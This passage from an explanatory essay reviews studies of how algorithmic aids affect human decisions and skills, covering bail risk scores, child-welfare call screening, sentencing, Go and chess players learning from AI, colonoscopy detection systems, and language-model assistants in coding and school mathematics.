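|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Cash bail recommended | 36% | 35% |
| Cash bail imposed | 25% | 26% |
| Decisions against the recommendation | 30% | 24% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation somewhat more often after seeing it, but imposed cash bail about as often as before. To judge whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to consider two kinds of error: signature bonds for people who then reoffended, and cash bail for people who would not have. Selective labels hide the second kind, but the researchers could still tell from the trial whether it became more or less common. Cases were randomly assigned to be decided with or without the score, so about the same share of people in each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If, in every 100 cases, the judge gave signature bonds to three more such people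 with the score than without it, three fewer must have faced cash bail. The score made no detectable difference to either kind of error.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which showing the score would help, and found such cases only among defendants with fairly high scores and a warning about violence. Showing the score in just those cases would have reduced the error rate by about one percentage point.

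The score never decided a case by itself, so the researchers could only put bounds on how well it would have done. They found that it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail considerably more often than the judge did, and they conclude that it performs worse. That conclusion depends on how bad each error is. For new crimes of any kind, the data clearly favour the judge only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. For violent crimes, which are much rarer, the threshold in their 2024 preprint is 0.35. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts as the score, was also harsher than the judge.

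The Wisconsin and mid-Atlantic studies made different comparisons, so their seemingly opposite results may not conflict. The Wisconsin score recommended cash bail for more than a third of defendants, while the judge imposed it on a quarter. A harsher rule tends to make more errors of this kind even if it ranks defendants well. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed to remove such differences, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues took the recommendations as they stood. A score could therefore rank defendants better than judges do and still recommend bail too readily. A county could correct this by moving the cut-off.

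The trial results are provisional, since they cover only about 40% of the enrolled cases. The same judge decided cases with and without the score, so the trial would understate the score's effect if the judge learned something from the scores and applied it to other defendants. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), also found little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. It found hints that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on courts, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

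### Call workers with faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, telephone hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns its records on a family into a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects how likely the children are to be removed from home or reported again. If the removal part of the score is 18 or more, the tool marks the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

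For a time, a fault made the tool read some records as zeros, so the displayed score was sometimes too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what workers did. The data cover 11,802 calls from before and after the tool came into use.

The workers responded to the tool. They still investigated about 45% of calls overall, but among calls that deserved the mandatory mark, the share rose from 58% to 71%. They were less likely to follow the tool when it was wrong, investigating 66% of all the calls it marked as mandatory but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They were even better at making up for scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the calls whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of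 the others. These seem to have been good choices, because social workers opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited and for 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues see this as a reason to let people contradict the machine. Their results show that workers kept using other evidence after the tool arrived, but not that they noticed errors in the scores. The underrated calls really were more serious, so a worker who never looked at the score would also have investigated more of them.

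The call workers look much better than the bail judges, partly because the studies measure performance differently. In the child-welfare study, a score counts as wrong if it differs from what the tool should have shown. A score that is correct in this sense can still be wrong about a particular child, and the study doesn't test whether workers who depart from a correct score improve on it. The study of bail overrides tests whether judges improve on the score when they depart from it, using what defendants did after release.

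A fault in the data is also easier to make up for than an ordinary wrong prediction. The call workers had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, where the missing facts were still correct. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who start later will do as well. The bail judges, by contrast, generally decided from the report that contained the score, before a hearing that usually took less than five minutes. People can thus be a useful safeguard when a tool is faulty and still reduce accuracy when it works properly.

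The evidence that the tool improved the workers' decisions overall is weaker. After the workers got the tool, the share of investigations that ended without services for the family fell from 63% to 56%. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and it also suffers from selective labels, because nobody visited the families whose calls the workers set aside.

### Mistakes or different aims

Researchers judge whether an override was an error by the outcome they chose to measure, but officials may have other aims. The Allegheny score estimates risk, but De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers must also consider how many investigators are free and whether someone has visited the family recently. A worker who trusts the score completely can therefore still have a good reason not to act on it.

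This objection is strongest in sentencing, where judges may legally pursue several aims at once. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened when judges in Virginia received risk scores. According to their 2019 version, people with high scores got longer felony sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones. But Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. According to the summary of a talk by Stevenson in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), there were explicit instructions to use the scores to lower the prison population.

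The Virginia judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which Stevenson and Doleac interpret as a sign that the judges had other aims. In their simulations, strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. Young people reoffend more often, so a risk score counts youth against a defendant, whereas a judge may see it as a reason for mercy. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a lighter sentence than the score suggests hasn't necessarily misjudged the risk.

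This defence is harder to make for bail decisions, because judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime. Judges might still care more about violence than about missed court dates, so the researchers repeated the analysis with each kind of misconduct weighted by its cost to society. By that measure, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When the researchers split defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy were also more likely to beat it on racial fairness, so the weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for fairness. These checks can't rule out an aim that applies in all the groups, such as keeping parents with their children.

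Some overrides are hard to defend on any view of what bail is for. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift, too soon for the change to have reflected a considered view about public safety.

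Other omitted aims may serve the judge more than the public. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual practice afterwards, and the rate of misconduct changed little throughout.

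Fear of blame may also explain a result from Kentucky, where bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Albright, an economist, found that recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article about this research, notes that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even where the predictions of risk stayed the same. Albright suggests that a lenient recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake, because the judge can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. If so, a court could change its judges' decisions by rewriting the recommendations, without making the predictions more accurate.

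## Studies of human skill after working with machines

A machine's bail recommendation can change a judge's decision without teaching the judge anything about risk. To find out whether people have learned from a machine, researchers have to take it away and test how well those people decide without it (their *retained skill*).

To measure how working with a machine changes people's skill, researchers need a comparison group that practises for just as long without it, and they should test both groups before and after. If researchers assign the machine at random, the two groups start out about equally skilled, so the first test is unnecessary. The comparison group is still needed, because people improve with practice and the cases they face change over time. Most of the evidence about professionals lacks such a group.

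### Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Other superhuman programs followed in 2017, and professionals could study with them between matches. Professionals play their matches without the programs' help, so researchers can use the game records to measure unaided skill.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, the superhuman program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the program's own best move. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If the program's move gives a 52% chance of winning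 and the player's move gives 49%, the score is 97.

The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. The analysis adjusts for differences between players, so stronger newcomers alone don't explain the rise. The improvement raised a player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points per move on average. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if these gains simply add up, they total about 18 percentage points.

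Players also began playing new sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that created a sequence not already in their records. These novel moves were 0.61 points worse than other moves before superhuman AI, but only 0.09 points worse afterwards. They improved by 1.11 points, almost twice as much as other moves. However, if each game has one novel move among its first 60, these moves account for only about 3% of the total improvement. They could have contributed more by leading to positions in which players chose better moves, but the analysis doesn't measure that.

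The players might simply have memorised the programs' openings. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in five ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at later stages of the game. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the records, yet moves 21 to 50 had improved too.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's best line, where a memorised line would be of no use. These replies had also improved.
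- They looked only at novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and these too came earlier in the game than before.
- They added 600,000 moves from games the program played against itself, dated as if they came before 2016. A human move copied from those games would no longer count as novel, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

These results make it unlikely that players only recited whole openings, but they may still have memorised local sequences. A Go player can learn a good sequence for one corner of the board and use it in a position that is new as a whole. A player may also have learned a move from a different program, or learned KataGo's second choice, and either would count as the player's own idea under the first test. Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorisation can't be the sole explanation, and they don't estimate how much it contributed.

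The study has no comparison group, because every professional could learn from the new programs. The timing is still strong evidence, since it is hard to think of anything else that would have changed professional Go so abruptly in those two years. The players also kept training with the programs, so the study shows that people can make better decisions on their own while they continue to learn from a machine, but not how long the gain would last if they lost access to it.

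### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Go players had to work out for themselves what the programs' moves had in common. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such ideas inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess better than any human, and teach them to people. An earlier version of the work, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), describes human and machine knowledge as two regions that partly overlap. The researchers looked for concepts in the machine's region but outside the human one.

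Each concept came as a set of chess positions with AlphaZero's solutions but no explanation in words. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve such positions, studied examples with solutions, and then tried again. All four did better after studying.

If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. The study also had no comparison group that practised on similar positions without seeing the solutions, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to an unusual kind of puzzle. Schut and colleagues present the human study as a preliminary proof of concept. It is notable mainly for its participants, who had hardly anyone left to learn the same things from.

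### One rule from the machine

A machine can also supply a rule short enough to remember. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) built a computer game in which the player runs a kitchen by assigning chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server. The aim is to finish four burgers in as few steps as possible. The workers have different strengths, and sometimes leaving one idle is better than giving them a job they do slowly.

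The researchers' program searched for the single rule that would help players most. It started from records of how people had played, and from a calculation of the best possible play. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the final score if a player in situation *s* takes action *a* and plays perfectly from then on. The value of a rule is the sum of

*Q*(*s*, action under the rule) − *Q*(*s*, action the person took)

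over all the recorded situations to which the rule applies. A rule that corrects a common but harmless habit gets a low value, and one that corrects a costly mistake gets a high value. The calculation assumes that following the rule wouldn't much change which situations players get into.

Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned new players to see this rule, a rule that earlier players had recommended, a rule from a simpler program, or none. The simpler program picked out actions that are common in perfect play, whether or not they matter much. In the easier version of the game, with 1,317 players, 35% of those who saw the main program's rule played perfectly in the last round, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. In the harder version, with 1,011 players, the chef left after two rounds, and the best rule became "Server should cook twice", which seems wrong because the server cooks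 slowly. Of the players who saw it, 19% played perfectly in the end, compared with less than 1% of the others. Players without a rule took four rounds to play as well as this group did in its first.

The gap between 19% and 1% partly reflects how the game works. Perfect play without the chef requires the server to cook twice, so anyone who followed the earlier players' advice to have the server cook only once could not play perfectly. But the better rule, having the server cook twice, covers only two of the many assignments in a game, and players had to work out the rest themselves. They also followed this rule more often as they gained experience, which suggests that they came to understand why it helped.

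The rule stayed on the screen through the final round, so the study did not test how people performed without it. It comes closer to such a test than most studies of advice do, because the machine gave no answers about particular moves and anyone could write down the rule and keep it. Researchers could find out how people perform without the rule by hiding it for a final round and adding another round in a kitchen with different workers.

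### Colonoscopies with the machine switched off

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics began using an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a randomised trial, they used it on some days and not on others.

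*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period and method | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
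| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it is off.

The AI days were chosen at random, but the before-and-after comparison was not randomised and included no clinics without AI. Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, which would also happen if those clinics' high rates that autumn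 had been due to chance.

The last row of the table makes the result harder to interpret, because doctors with AI found adenomas slightly less often than they had without it a few months earlier, though that difference could be chance. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that this kind of AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. A change in the patients or the workload could have lowered both of the later rates. So could a real loss of skill, because the AI can only mark what the doctor brings into the camera's view. Budzyń and colleagues add that if doctors in the earlier trials had also become worse at working without AI, those trials would have exaggerated its benefit.

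The harm to patients is less clear than the headline figure suggests. Doctors found the same number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination, and they found cancer in six examinations before and eight after. Both findings are rare, though, so the study could easily have missed a change.

### Later studies of the same question

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

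| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but afterwards they kept no measurable gain once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Neither group showed a loss. For the experienced doctors, the interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so the trial doesn't flatly contradict the Polish result.

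The two studies also differ in whether the doctors were still using AI. The Polish doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of knowledge, since a doctor who has stopped looking carefully can start again. But doctors in most clinics would be like the Polish doctors, usually working with AI but sometimes without it.

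The inexperienced doctors' results stayed flat, but these trainees might have been expected to improve in the 17 months or so that passed, on average, between their first phase and their last. Without a comparison group that trained for as long without AI, nobody can tell whether AI held them back. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese hospital for three years while half its examination rooms had AI. Adenoma detection didn't decline in the rooms without AI, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived got better even without it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not cause a loss of skill. It also wrongly states that the loss of skill in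 the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, although that study included only experienced ones.

"Robust" is too strong for the Japanese study as well. Doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, and all the doctors in the study used both rooms with AI and rooms without it. *Reply to Henry and East* acknowledges that this makes it difficult to separate the direct effect of AI from any skill the doctors gained from it. Patients in the rooms without AI also had more than twice as many invasive cancers, which the researchers attribute to patient differences that their matching missed.

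A 2026 review of clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. The later results make a large and lasting loss among experienced doctors less likely, but they don't rule out the smaller or temporary loss that Budzyń and colleagues may have seen.

### Practising with a language model

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence, though mostly about people who are still learning. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. All could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was especially wide on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an engineer needs to check an assistant's work.

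In a larger trial, described in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey as they practised mathematics. Some used GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot, some used a tutor version instructed to give hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their usual materials. Compared with the students who had only their usual materials, grades during practice were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor. In an exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than those students, and the tutor group scored about the same as them.

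Assisted performance was therefore a poor measure of learning. The tutor more than doubled the students' practice grades but had little effect on their exam results. A school that looked only at practice grades would have judged both versions a success.

The two trials show engineers and students failing to acquire a skill, not losing one they already had. Failing to learn can happen within an hour, whereas forgetting may take years. Lenharo also reports a study of accountants who had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than a decade. When their employer took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

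### Answers, hints and rules

| What people used | What it supplied | Performance without it | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go programs | Best moves and chances of winning | Better | None |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Example positions with solutions | Better | None |
| Kitchen rule | One rule | Better, with the rule still visible | Random |
| Polish colonoscopy AI | Marks on the screen | Worse | None |
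| Norwegian colonoscopy AI | Marks on the screen | No clear change | None |
| Japanese colonoscopy AI | Marks on the screen | Same or better | None |
| Coding assistant | Help with the task | Worse | Random |
| School chatbot | Answers on request | Worse | Random |
| School tutor | Hints | No clear change | Random |

Answers from machines seem to harm skill in some settings and build it in others, so rules and concepts are not the only way to improve. In the school trial, both groups used the same language model, and only the group that could get answers fell behind. But Go programs also mostly supply answers. They give a move and a number, with no reason for either, and professionals improved more in a few years than in the previous six decades. The chess players also learned from solutions.

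The timing of the machine's answer seems to matter more. Go players consult the program after a game or in training, and then have to play without it. A student with a chatbot gets the answer when they would otherwise have had to work it out. Go programs also give feedback, because players can try their own moves and see how each one changes the chance of winning. The pooled experiments suggested that outcome feedback helps people use a machine, and it also seems to help Go players when they play without one.

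Making people answer first isn't enough for them to learn. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022), people made choices about nutrition with help from a simulated AI. Those who saw a recommendation and an explanation made better choices but learned nothing about nutrition, even if they had to choose before seeing either. Those who saw only the explanation made better choices and also learned. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that this group learned because they had to think through the explanation to reach a decision.

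Someone who sees the right answer after making a choice can accept it without studying it. Go professionals have a reason to study their mistakes, because their next opponent will exploit them. The difference between the studies may be partly due to the participants' motives, as well as to what the machine supplied. Nobody has separated these two explanations by giving the same kind of help to people who expect to be tested without the machine and to people who don't.

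In *Boosting human competences with interpretable and explainable artificial intelligence*, Herzog and Franklin (2024) argue that designers should aim directly for skills that people retain. In behavioural science, a "boost" is an intervention that improves people's own ability to decide, rather than steering a particular decision. They distinguish between two abilities that AI could boost, judging when to trust an AI and making accurate judgments without one. They prefer models simple enough to understand completely, such as short decision trees, to complex models with added explanations, because those explanations can't fully match what the model computes. A doctor who has used a short tree for a year might memorise it.

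The kitchen rule is close to this approach, as was Burgess's 1928 parole score, which anyone with a list of its 21 factors could add up. The approach can pass on only as much of a machine's advantage as a person can remember. One rule was enough to help with four burgers, but a model that reads X-rays may not reduce to a short rule.

### If the machine is always there

A decline in unaided skill may not matter if a machine is always available. Many people have lost the ability to find their way without satellite navigation and don't miss it. The surgeon Nabil Chehade makes this case for medicine in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026). He once worried that younger surgeons, trained in keyhole and robotic methods, wouldn't know how to open a patient's abdomen when something went wrong. He says that 15 or 20 years later, they can deal with many of those complications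 without opening the abdomen.

A calculation with the loan officer from the first section supports him. The officer gets 70% right alone and 76% with the model, and suppose that after a year of using it the officer would get only 65% right without it. If the model is unavailable for a share *p* of the loans, the officer's average is

76(1 − *p*) + 65*p*

This stays above the original 70% until *p* reaches 6/11, or about 55%. If the model is unavailable for 1% of loans, the lost skill lowers overall accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points compared with an officer who had kept the old 70%, so a bank has little reason to pay for practice sessions to prevent it.

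The calculation treats every case as equally important, but the machine may fail when most is at stake. Aviation is the usual example, and Fortune (2025) mentions earlier evidence that professionals there relied too much on automation at the expense of safety. Pilots may rarely need to fly by hand, but the stakes can be high when they do, so the average over all flights is the wrong measure. Tanner also quotes Eric Poon of Duke Health on reliance in hospitals: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable".

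The calculation also assumes that performance with the machine stays at 76% while the person's own skill declines. That is reasonable if the person only passes on the machine's answers, but wrong if the result depends on both. Suppose an AI marks 70% of the growths in a bowel, a doctor would notice 60%, and each misses growths independently of the other. Together they miss 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, and find 88%. If the doctor's share falls to 40%, together they find only 82%. The Polish figures are consistent with something like this, since detection with the AI on was no better than it had been before the AI was introduced. But *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 American colonoscopies in which doctors at all levels of skill detected more adenomas with AI. Any loss of skill there was evidently too small to cancel the benefit.

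Lost skill matters most where the person's job is to catch the machine's mistakes. The loan officer in the first section corrected five of the model's errors, which required knowing something about loans. The engineers in Anthropic's trial were weakest at finding errors, so a company that relies on such engineers to check AI-written code would lose its safeguard while the AI was working normally. Chehade's surgeons avoided this problem because better technology replaced both the original operation and the fallback. Until then, a patient with a serious complication still needed someone who could open the abdomen.

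People who learned their job before machines were introduced may not notice the problem, because they still have the skill. In The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026), the physician Rachael Bedard writes that she uses AI all the time and is confident in her mastery of what doctors do, but worries about her students. If trainees never acquire that mastery, the loss will show only when their teachers retire. Hospitals would then have fewer people who can check whether a machine is right. To measure the accuracy of the chest X-ray model, Agarwal and colleagues needed five experienced specialists, who had learned to read X-rays without it, to read every case.
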